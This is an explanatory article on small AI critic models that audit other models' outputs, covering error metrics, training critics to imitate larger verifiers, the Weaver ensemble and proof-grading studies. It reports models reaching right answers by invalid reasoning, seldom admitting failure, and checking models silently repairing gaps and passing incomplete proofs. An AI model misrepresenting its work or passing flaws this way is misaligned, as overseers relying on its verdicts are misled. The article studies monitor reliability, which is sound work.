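# Small learned critics as auditors of proofs, medical answers and other open-ended outputs

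## What is a small critic, and what does it mean to have no ground truth?

A small critic is a compact AI model that reads another AI system's output and judges it with a pass or a flag, a score, or sometimes a written criticism. Developers often train one to reproduce the verdicts of a larger, more expensive model so that they can afford to check every output. When there is an answer key, they can measure the critic's accuracy by counting how often its verdicts are correct. Mathematical proofs in ordinary prose and replies to patients' questions have no answer key, so it is much less clear how far to trust a critic's verdicts on them.

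Suppose a hospital system uses a language model to write several thousand replies a day to patients' messages, but its physicians have time to read only a few dozen. A small model on the hospital's own computers reads the rest and flags those that look unsafe. Real hospitals are receiving more messages. American patients wrote 2.5 portal messages each in 2025, up from 0.99 in 2020, according to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*, a summary of records from 2,067 hospitals. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that staff had more to read at one large New York health system, where a model drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

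Physicians can review everything only when there is little to review. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched all 100 conversations between patients and the chatbot AMIE as they happened. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which is closer to the imagined hospital, a language model labelled some 20,000 real mental-health conversations for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and clinicians read 600 of them, chosen at random.

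In the hospital, the model that writes the replies is the *audited model*. The *teacher* is the larger verifier, or group of verifiers, whose verdicts the small critic learned to reproduce. The *reference standard* is the best available judgement to measure the critic against, such as that of a panel of physicians or a computer-checked proof. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model as the critic, and 12 physicians' grades of 840 medical texts as the reference standard.

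The teacher needs to be kept apart from the reference standard because the two can disagree. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had large models repeat specialists' comparisons of medical answers. The models generally picked the same overall winner but diverged below first place. Their average correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly below zero for a jury of models. A critic that copied one of these judges perfectly would always agree with its teacher but would be no closer to the specialists than the teacher was.

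### Three ways to lack an answer key

People say "no ground truth" of three rather different situations, and an audit can promise different things in each.

Sometimes the truth exists but takes too much work to establish for every output. Mathematicians can settle whether each step in a proof follows by translating the proof into a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every inference, but this takes far more work than one reading by a small model. The translator may also repair a gap on the way, so that the computer accepts a proof the audited model never wrote. In cases like this, the auditor can measure the critic's error rate in the ordinary way, by fully checking a random sample of outputs, counting the critic's mistakes and inferring the rate for the rest.

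Sometimes we learn whether an answer was right only much later, or never. Suppose a model tells a patient with a tight chest to rest and call again on Monday. Whether that was safe depends partly on what happens over the weekend, and the hospital may never find out. Even a known outcome is limited evidence, because many patients recover whatever advice they get. The most informative cases may also be missing. No patient in the AMIE study needed to be sent to emergency care, so the trial could not show how the chatbot handles a patient who does. An auditor can still judge whether a competent physician, knowing only what the model knew, would have approved the reply, and can later compare those verdicts with any recorded outcomes. Until then, the result describes whether replies met the standard of care, and nobody should report it as a rate of harm.

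Experts sometimes disagree about what is right. HealthBench is a large collection of health conversations in which physicians judged whether a model's answers met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians independently rated each of 30 chatbot conversations about adolescent mental health, and their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study attributes this to real differences in clinical judgement about when a criterion applies, not to carelessness.

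When experts disagree, the usual remedy is a majority vote, which hides the disagreement. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) objects that a label backed by six experts out of ten then counts the same as a unanimous one. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that even an independent expert scores lower when the labels are uncertain. A critic's score of 80% might therefore be poor, or it might be about as good as anyone could get. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) goes further and argues that 94% accuracy against a contested standard does not mean the outputs match clinical reality 94% of the time.

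Some contested work may still be auditable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the borderline ones. Part of that pattern arises because the same votes defined both quality and disagreement, but a weaker version remained after they corrected for the overlap. They also found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical ambiguity left the odds unchanged. Fuller case descriptions would therefore reduce some of the disagreement, but probably not much, because the effect explained only about 3% of the variance.

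*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters for every verdict they find reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. In an experiment on toxic comments, the usual forced-choice method selected an automated judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by the proposed method. With these labels, an auditor can report how often a critic's verdict falls outside what a named panel would accept. For a contested treatment recommendation, conformity to the panel is probably the most an auditor can claim.

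A single reply to a patient can involve all of this. It may state a drug's maximum dose, advise waiting two days, and recommend a treatment on which specialists are divided. An overall figure for how often the critic is "correct" about such replies has no clear meaning.

### Counting a critic's errors

Suppose the physicians do, for once, read 100 replies with care, and the small critic reads the same 100. The counts are fictitious.

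| | Critic flags | Critic passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly flawed | 6 | 4 (misses) | 10 |
| Sound | 9 (false alarms) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all outputs that are truly flawed, here 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of flawed outputs that the critic flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that the critic flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Many researchers instead report *specificity*, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, here 90%.

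Plain accuracy is 87%, since the critic is right about 6 flawed and 81 sound replies. A critic that passed everything would score higher, at 90%. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging sensitivity and specificity. The critic in the table gets (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%, and the critic that passes everything gets 50%, the same as random guessing.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The critic and the physicians agree on 87 of the 100 replies. If the critic had assigned its 15 flags at random, the expected agreement would have been 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.78. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

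Kappa falls when flaws become rare, even if a critic's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same. If one reply in 100 were flawed instead of ten, this critic's kappa would drop from 0.41 to about 0.09, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 75%. Largely for this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing between automated judges. It describes two real judges tested on 1,000 outputs, of which 83 broke a safety policy. One judge missed 20 violations and had an accuracy of 85%; the other missed 36 and had an accuracy of 90%, so choosing by accuracy would have favoured the judge that missed more violations.

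Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of missed flaws and false alarms. In a hospital, a missed flaw may injure someone, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a physician's time, so it is safer to report the two rates separately.

The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in two of the original papers. Collot and colleagues count a violation as the positive case, so their false positive is a sound output that the judge flags. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal use the term for a wrong answer that the judge accepts. From here on, a *miss* is a flawed output that the critic passes, a *false alarm* is a sound output that it flags, and sensitivity is the share of flawed outputs that it flags, whichever convention a paper follows.

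These numbers also depend on who supplied the rows of the table. If the rows hold the teacher's verdicts instead of the physicians', the same arithmetic measures agreement with the teacher, which can be high while both models are wrong. Relatedly, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a judge and the model it evaluates have the same gaps in knowledge, agreement metrics cannot distinguish accurate evaluation from "shared ignorance". The 49 studies it reviewed had little human checking for this. Thirteen used no human experts, and the median number among the others was three.

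### Why use a small one?

Given these doubts, a hospital might prefer to send every reply to the best large model available, but the cost per reply matters when there are thousands a day. Aali and colleagues chose to train models of 8 billion parameters or fewer because these run on consumer-grade graphics cards. Of the reasons to use a small critic, cost is the most likely to stop applying, since large verifiers may become cheap enough to read everything.

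Privacy is a stronger reason to use a small critic, because a model that runs inside the hospital never sends patient data out of the building. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, built a critic of 32 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. They trained it on physicians' scores rather than a teacher's verdicts, so it is small but not imitation-trained. When they tested whether large commercial models favour their own answers, they had to leave out the emergency-department cases because they could not send real patients' records to an outside service.

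A hospital that holds its own copy of a critic can also keep it unchanged. The company behind a hosted model may update or retire it, and an auditor then cannot reproduce the old verdicts. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter judge with fixed hardware, fixed software and no random sampling, and describes its output as almost deterministic. An unchanged critic repeats its mistakes, but this lets an outsider find and confirm them.

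Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, give much the same reasons for specially trained judges, but note that these judges lose some alignment with the largest models. Imitation-trained critics remain uncommon in medicine. Five of the 134 studies in their review trained a smaller judge on a stronger model's outputs.

### Tested in one place, used in another

To measure a critic, researchers need to know which outputs are flawed, so they mostly test critics on tasks where they can check, even though people want critics for tasks where no such check exists. Elasky and colleagues, who studied whether a critic's objections help a weaker judge, wrote of the code and logic puzzles they chose: "they have oracles. The domains we care most about do not."

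Some studies differ from the hospital's case in more than subject, because their judges have an answer key and the hospital's critic does not. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, each judge receives the question, the student's reasoning and the correct reference answer. The judge in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* also receives the correct answer, including for medical exam questions. *CompassVerifier* (2025) separates the two tasks, calling judgement with a key "objective" and judgement without one "subjective". The second name is misleading, because the category includes finding a faulty step in an argument, which has little to do with taste.

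Even when a test has no answer key, the flaws it contains can differ from those found in real use. Aali and colleagues rightly gave their critics no reference answers. But to get enough errors of every severity, they instructed the audited model to insert them. Judging from their published error rates, physicians rated roughly 55% of the test outputs unsafe. A working hospital system would presumably produce a far smaller share of unsafe outputs. Sensitivity does not mathematically depend on how common flaws are, but it does depend on what kind they are, and deliberately inserted errors may be easier to spot than those a good model makes unprompted.

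Using mathematics problems with known final answers does not remove the difficulty. In pilot debates on such problems, Elasky and colleagues found models reaching correct answers through nonsensical intermediate steps, even on olympiad problems released only in the previous few months. If a critic of reasoning is scored against the final answers, every correct objection to one of those steps counts as a false alarm.

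## How is a small critic trained to imitate a larger verifier?

When there is no answer key, a small critic can be trained on a larger model's verdicts instead. To build such a critic, the hospital's engineers would collect several thousand past replies, have a large model label each one, and discard the labels they distrusted. They would then fine-tune a small existing model, which means training it further, on the remaining examples and test it on replies it had never seen.

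### Collecting, labelling and filtering

The collected outputs should resemble those the critic will later judge, but they must also contain enough flaws for it to learn from. These aims conflict when flaws are rare. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter critic to judge whether coding agents had fixed reported software problems. For the main stage of training, they used every available failed attempt and sampled an equal number of successes. A critic trained on an even mix may flag too many outputs when most are sound, so its cut-off would need to be reset on data with a realistic share of flaws.

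The teacher needs checking before it labels anything. In *SAGE*, Le, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a judge of search results at LinkedIn and compared the teacher's grades with a few hundred assigned by product experts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.67 to 0.77 over several rounds of revision. The first gain, from 0.67 to 0.71, came from correcting the experts' grades, because the experts had missed evidence in long documents that the teacher had found. Moving the experts' grades towards the teacher's is legitimate when the experts were wrong, but it makes the final figure harder to interpret.

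A label can be a verdict, a probability or a written criticism. In *VeriFine*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 answer yes/no questions about the reasoning of driving models, such as whether a proposed action was safe in the scene, then trained a 2-billion-parameter critic to reproduce the answers. Hu and Chong wanted explanations, so they gave GPT-5.5 a successful and a failed attempt at the same problem, had it analyse what made the difference, and rewrote the analyses to fit one attempt at a time. The verdicts came from software tests, so their critic imitates GPT-5.5 only in its explanations. GPT-5.5 also had the advantage of comparing two attempts, while the critic sees only one attempt when it is used.

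Developers can filter the labels by keeping only those that a second model agrees with. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, with GPT-4 as the teacher and GPT-3.5 as the second model. On one training set, the filter raised the critic's agreement with human preferences from 70.0% to 72.8%; on another, agreement fell from 73.4% to 72.5%. Aali and colleagues also filtered the examples for their medical critic. An agreement filter removes some wrong labels, but it probably also removes hard cases, and it cannot catch a mistake that both models make.

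### What the loss passes on

During fine-tuning, a *loss* measures how far the critic's response is from the teacher's label, and training adjusts the critic's parameters to make the average loss smaller. Let q be the critic's probability that a reply is flawed, and let y be 1 if the teacher flagged the reply and 0 if it passed it. For these *hard labels* the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

L = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

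If the teacher flagged the reply, a critic that gave a flag probability q = 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11, and one that gave q = 0.1 incurs 2.30. Hard labels record only whether the teacher flagged each reply, so a reply flagged with 51% confidence counts as much in training as one flagged with 99%.

When the teacher supplies a probability p, developers can put it in place of y:

L = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

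This loss is smallest when q equals p, so the critic learns to match the teacher's estimate of how likely each reply is to be flawed. Each example then carries more information, but the critic also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher gives a dangerous reply a 2% chance of being flawed, the loss penalises the critic for giving it a higher chance.

For a written criticism, the critic learns to predict the teacher's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If x is the reply under review and w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the criticism and final verdict, the loss is

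L = −Σₜ log q(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Hu and Chong trained on the explanations in this way, and Liu and colleagues used an equivalent loss. The critic learns the teacher's reasons, its vocabulary and which points to mention. However, the verdict has little weight in the loss. If a one-token verdict follows a 300-token criticism, it contributes only one of the 301 terms in the loss, so a critic can achieve a low loss by writing like its teacher while often reaching the wrong conclusion.

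The evidence suggests that very small critics do not judge better when they write out their reasons. Zhou and colleagues compared eight critics built on the same 2-billion-parameter model, and those that output scores directly matched human ratings better than those that generated text. Among the text-writing critics, reasoning before the score improved the correlation with human ratings by only 0.01 and took more than five times as long. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that criticise first with judges that give the verdict first, using each to train other models. Verdict-first judges generally produced better models, especially when the judge was a weak one of 3 billion parameters. The suggested explanation is that when a weak judge writes an inaccurate criticism first, the criticism makes its verdict less accurate too. However, a criticism written after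 the verdict played no part in producing it, so a physician should not read that criticism as the critic's reason for flagging a reply.

### Which outputs count as unseen?

A critic can score well by remembering its training examples, so the test outputs must not be closely related to those examples. Hu and Chong set aside 20% of the software problems, along with every attempt at them. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a far smaller critic, with about 300,000 parameters, that detects flawed reasoning roughly 100 times faster than a language-model judge. Its developers split the data by individual reasoning trace, with 80% for training. If several traces address the same question, some can end up in the training set and others in the test set, so the score may partly reflect familiarity with the question. The hospital should at least keep all replies to the same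 patient in the same set.

Even a careful split tests the critic only on outputs like those it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues' first critic had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on mostly ordinary driving scenes, but only 0.07 on harder scenes, where pedestrians or obstacles intruded into the car's lane. A retrained critic reached 0.74 on the harder scenes, and the final version reached 0.82 over both sets, compared with 0.85 for the teacher. The team also revised the teacher's scoring rules between rounds, so it is unclear how much of the initial drop was due to the small model and how much to the rules it had learned.

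### A short history

The best-known early critics learned from people. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned language models on human raters' criticisms of summaries. In 2024 the company introduced CriticGPT, which criticised code and learned partly from bugs that contractors had inserted on purpose. Both were meant to help human reviewers notice flaws.

GPT-4 became the standard teacher once it was available. Liu and colleagues name three training datasets built on its judgements in 2023 and 2024: JudgeLM, Auto-J and the Preference Collection. Developers fine-tuned small open models on these datasets because GPT-4 was expensive and they could neither inspect nor control it.

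Reinforcement learning has since replaced plain imitation as the main way to train judges. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method lets the judge write any reasoning it likes and gives it a reward of 1 if its final verdict matches a "gold" label and 0 if it does not. A critic trained this way doesn't have to copy a teacher's prose, but if a larger model supplied the gold labels, the critic is still learning to reproduce that model's verdicts.

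### Weaver: 33 verifiers distilled into one

The teacher can also be a group of models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a project at Stanford, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Together AI. Its teacher was a weighted combination of 33 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters each. Some were judges prompted to say whether an answer was correct, and others were reward models, which output a score. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answered each question 100 times, and Weaver picked the answer it rated most likely to be right.

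On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, Llama's first answer was right 43% of the time, but for 81% of questions at least one of its 100 answers was right. Individual verifiers were poor at finding a right answer. *Weaver*, an earlier summary of the project (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, 2025), reports their accuracies as between 43% and 62%. But the verifiers' joint choice was right 91% of the time when 20 or more of them agreed, and 48% of the time when they split evenly.

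Weaver exploits this by estimating each verifier's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. It first converts every score into a vote, 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". Let π be the share of answers that are truly correct, aᵢ the chance that verifier i votes 1 on a correct answer, and bᵢ the chance that it votes 1 on a wrong one. If the verifiers' errors are independent given the truth, then for any two of them

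Pr(Sᵢ = 1, Sⱼ = 1) = π aᵢaⱼ + (1 − π) bᵢbⱼ

where S stands for a vote. Anyone can find the left side by counting votes, without knowing which answers are right. Each verifier also has to satisfy Pr(Sᵢ = 1) = π aᵢ + (1 − π) bᵢ. With 33 verifiers there are 528 pairs and only 66 unknown values of a and b, and the program searches for the values that fit all the counts best.

To see why agreement reveals accuracy, subtract the rate at which two verifiers would both vote 1 if their votes were unrelated. What remains is

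π(1 − π)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

The difference a − b measures how well a verifier separates correct answers from wrong ones, so two verifiers that do this well agree more often than chance. The product of their differences would be the same if both were negative, so agreement alone cannot distinguish good verifiers from reliably wrong ones. The method therefore has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance.

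Weaver then combines the votes by Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and two verifiers each vote 1 on 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. A vote of 1 from either doubles the odds that an answer is correct, so two such votes turn odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the second verifier duplicates the first, its vote adds no information, and the probability is only 67%. The 80% figure therefore depends on the assumption that the verifiers are independent. That assumption is doubtful, since Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of extra verifiers to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

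The method needs a few labels, despite the summary's claim to work without them. The team used known answers to about 1% of the questions, or 5 to 10 per test, to estimate π and set the cut-off scores at which a vote becomes a 1. Average accuracy was 84.5% with cut-offs set this way and 79.0% with a fixed cut-off of 0.5. In the main results, over four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, the full system picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time. Llama's first answers were right 68.4% of the time, and its most common answers 72.2%.

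Running 33 models on every answer takes a lot of compute, so the team trained one critic of about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined probability. The critic sees only the question and answer, and was trained with cross-entropy loss. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method picked a correct answer.

| | First answer | Critic, trained on 5% of the data | Critic, trained on 80% | Full Weaver |
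|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9 | 42.6 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| MMLU College | 82.6 | 83.5 | 93.1 | 94.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 69.2 | 87.8 | 90.2 |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report in some parts of their paper that the critic kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and in others that it kept 98.7%, while the figures in their table give 97% to 98%. This measure is generous, because taking the first answer on MMLU College would already keep 87% of Weaver's performance. The critic kept about 95% of Weaver's improvement over the first answer on GPQA Diamond and 85% to 88% on the other three benchmarks, which is still a good result for a model this small. When it was trained on only 5% of the data, however, it did no better than taking the first answer.

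The 98% is weak evidence about new questions because the paper describes the split between training and test data only as 80:20. Each question came with 100 answers. If the team put some of a question's answers in training and others in the test, the critic could have learned which final answer Weaver favoured for that question and then looked for it. The same team grouped answers by question to prevent such leakage in a separate experiment on prompts, so they may well have done so here too.

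The critic appears to cut total computation by about 97% and the computation used for checking by more than 99.9%. The paper reports 35.35 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) per question for Weaver and 1.01 for the critic. That is a saving of 97.1%, but the paper gives it as 99.97%. The most likely explanation is that both totals include roughly 1 exaFLOP for generating the 100 answers. The paper also reports that the critic adds 0.57% to the computation used for generation, which would be about 0.006 exaFLOPs, compared with about 34 for Weaver's verifiers. The saving on checking is the relevant one for a hospital whose model writes the replies anyway.

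A harder problem is that Weaver tests the critic on selection rather than auditing. To pick the best of 100 answers, a critic only has to score one correct answer above all the wrong ones. An auditor who sees one answer at a time needs a fixed cut-off between right and wrong answers. Suppose the critic scores the right answer 0.3 and the wrong one 0.2 on one question, then 0.7 and 0.6 on another. It selects correctly both times, but no single cut-off passes both right answers and stops both wrong ones. On the 19% of GPQA Diamond questions where all 100 answers were wrong, an auditor should flag every answer, but the selection test counts the question as lost whatever the critic does. The test questions also have known final answers, so the results do not establish whether the critic can find a bad step in a proof or a dangerous omission in medical advice.

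### What agreement with a teacher proves

Suppose a teacher judges 90% of replies correctly, and its critic agrees with it 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 replies, the teacher judges 900 correctly and the critic disagrees with it on 50. If the only verdicts are pass and flag, exactly one of the two is right whenever the teacher and critic disagree. If the teacher is right in all 50 disagreements, the critic judges 900 − 50 = 850 replies correctly. If the teacher is wrong in all 50, the critic judges 900 + 50 = 950 correctly. The critic's accuracy therefore lies between 85% and 95%.

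In general, let e be the teacher's error rate, d the rate of disagreement, and x the share of all outputs on which the critic disagrees with a wrong teacher. The critic starts from the teacher's accuracy of 1 − e, gains x, and loses the remaining disagreements, d − x:

accuracy = (1 − e) + x − (d − x) = 1 − e − d + 2x

Since x is between 0 and the smaller of e and d, the accuracy is between 1 − e − d and 1 − |e − d|. If the disagreements were independent of the teacher's errors, x would be 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the accuracy would be 86%, near the bottom of the range.

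A critic can do better than that if some of the teacher's errors are random. Suppose the teacher flags a certain kind of unsafe reply seven times in ten and passes it otherwise. Training on many such replies pulls the critic towards a probability of 0.7, so with a cut-off at 0.5 it will flag them all. But training cannot average out an error that the teacher makes every time. In the earlier example, the critic can correct at most 50 of the teacher's 100 mistakes, so the two models agree on at least 50 wrong verdicts, which experts who read only the disagreements would never see.

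In the LinkedIn project, Le and colleagues measured how well the small critic, its teacher and human graders agreed with one another. On searches for people, kappa was 0.81 between the critic and the teacher, about 0.76 between the teacher and the graders, and about 0.72 between the critic and the graders. The critic's judgements cost 1/92 as much as the teacher's, which seems worth the lower agreement with graders when ranking search results. Quoting only the 0.81 would overstate how well the critic agreed with people.

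The bound also applies to accuracy over all outputs. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies were flawed, the critic could miss every flawed reply its teacher caught and still agree with the teacher on 95% of replies.

### Where else could the labels come from?

A developer can avoid the teacher's errors by training the critic on something other than the teacher's verdicts. In software, the obvious choice is whether the program passes its tests. Hu and Chong first trained their critic on GPT-5.5's explanations of 10,390 attempts. They then used reinforcement learning on about ten times as many attempts, giving the critic a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the test result and −1 otherwise.

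Before any training, the model passed almost everything, flagging only 51 of 14,704 failed attempts. After the first stage, its accuracy was 66%, the same as a critic that passed everything would have scored on that test set, but it caught 62% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 33%. The second stage raised accuracy to 78%, almost entirely by cutting the false-alarm rate to 15%. Hu and Chong did not train a critic by reinforcement learning alone, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from the method and how much from the extra data. Even with plentiful outcome labels, the critic caught only 64% of failures after the second stage. Outcomes are this quick and easy to obtain in few other fields, and certainly not in medicine.

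Buckley and colleagues trained their clinical critic on physicians' scores because human experts can judge qualities that no test measures. The choice of human raters matters, however. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports a comparison in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same texts for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A single crowdworker's ratings correlated at above 0.6 with the average of the other four, but the two panels' average ratings correlated with each other at only 0.006 to 0.072. A 32-billion-parameter judge's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61 and with the crowdworkers' at no more than 0.073. A developer who trained a critic on the crowdworkers' labels would have found the labels consistent, but the critic would have learned to judge something other than what the experts meant by quality.

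Experts are also too expensive to label hundreds of thousands of training examples. The LinkedIn team used its few hundred expert grades to correct the teacher, then had the teacher label the training data, which is probably the best use of a small expert budget. The critic can still learn any teacher errors that those few hundred cases didn't expose.

For mathematics, a formal checker such as Lean is a stricter source of labels, and its acceptances are about as reliable as labels get. Saad-Falcon and colleagues treat Lean as a perfect verifier where it applies but point out that it cannot process every proof. Proofs in ordinary prose must first be translated, which can introduce a different kind of labelling error. If the translator repairs a gap without flagging it, the flawed original gets the label "sound". If the translation fails, the original may still be correct, and a developer who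 labels it "flawed" trains the critic to reject correct proofs that are hard to formalise.

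## How well do small critics judge mathematical proofs?

On competition problems, the best small critics agree with expert graders almost as often as the experts agree with one another. They do worse on proofs unlike their training data, and their most common mistake is accepting a flawed proof.

Graders have to read the steps because a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. People graded the reasoning in solutions where a model had reached the known answer to a contest problem. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two models had similar scores on answers alone.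 Only 114 of more than 1,700 flawed solutions acknowledged that the model could not solve the problem.

### How reliable are the human grades?

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Its 13 graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave written reasons, using the official solution as a reference where one existed. Later in the project, they also saw a list of possible errors from the model o4-mini, but not its verdict. There is little sign that these lists biased the grades towards the model's opinion, since the graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts about as often before the lists were introduced as after.

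Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. If each grader makes mistakes independently at a rate p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 5%, so a single grader would be right about 95% of the time. However, the two graders' mistakes are probably not independent. Most disagreements arose because one grader had missed an error in the proof, and some errors are presumably subtle enough for both to miss. A single grader may therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time.

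Researchers also differ on what counts as a correct proof. Several use IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written olympiad proofs that experts graded from 0 to 7. Some count only a 7 as correct, while others also accept a 6. Experts agree less on exact grades than on pass or fail. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Their two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within a point of each other 85% of the time.

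### Small models without special training

The simplest way to get a critic is to instruct an existing open model to check proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested four open models this way, alongside GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models have 20 to 122 billion parameters, so they are small only compared with the frontier models. None of the six was given a reference solution or a marking scheme.

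Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the gap came from misses. The small models' miss rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average than the frontier models', while the false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The small models were also less consistent, giving three identical verdicts up to 25 percentage points less often when Naik and colleagues gave each model the same proof three times.

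Naik and colleagues found two common ways that models miss errors in proofs. Sometimes a model repeats the faulty step in its own analysis and declares it valid, as GPT-OSS-120B did with a proof that combined inequalities incorrectly. At other times, the model repairs the proof without saying so. For example, when a proof left out part of a case analysis, GPT-OSS-120B made up the missing justification and passed the proof. Filling a gap shows some mathematical ability, but the proof under review is still incomplete.

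The wording of the prompt strongly affects how models judge proofs. When a strict prompt demanded step-by-step checking, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many more correct ones, so the low miss rate does not show that they found the real errors. With this prompt, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%.

To find better prompts, Naik and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code write and revise them for GPT-OSS-120B, using 140 flawed proofs. The model found the right error in 137 of the proofs using at least one of the 12 resulting prompts. One prompt tells the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any repair, which takes advantage of the model's tendency to fill gaps. The count of 137 is somewhat uncertain, because GPT-5 Mini identified the "right" errors and the researchers checked only 15 of its annotations. Rejecting every proof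 that fails under any of the prompts would also reject more than a third of sound proofs, since some of the prompts do so on their own.

### Combining several verdicts

Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, this time for a set of prompts and a voting rule that would also accept sound proofs. The resulting *ensemble* calls the same model 12 times. It uses a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, including one that checks whether the conditions of every cited theorem hold. A proof passes if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it.

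Voting can reduce errors. Suppose each of 12 calls passes 40% of flawed proofs and 85% of sound ones, and the calls make their mistakes independently. The chance of eight or more passes is then about 6% for a flawed proof and 98% for a sound one. The real ensemble, 12 calls to GPT-OSS-120B, did much worse on IMO-GradingBench. It passed 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of sound ones, presumably because calls to one model tend to go wrong on the same proofs. A single call to GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort missed only 5% of flawed proofs.

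The ensemble was still much better than one prompt. On ProofBench, another set of expert-graded proofs, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs that got the same verdict three times from 76.8% to 92.0%. Using the best single prompt 12 times was less effective than the ensemble, and merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as the ordinary prompt. The variety of the prompts seems to matter more than their number.

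An auditor can also combine different models. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B grade all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. Each model received a reference solution and a general scoring rubric. Human graders had given 341 of the proofs a 6 or 7, which Grayzel counts as a pass. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

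| A proof passes if | Flawed proofs passed (of 659) | Sound proofs rejected (of 341) | Share of passed proofs that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three models pass it | 107 (16%) | 30 (9%) | 74% |
| All three models pass it | 45 (7%) | 76 (22%) | 85% |

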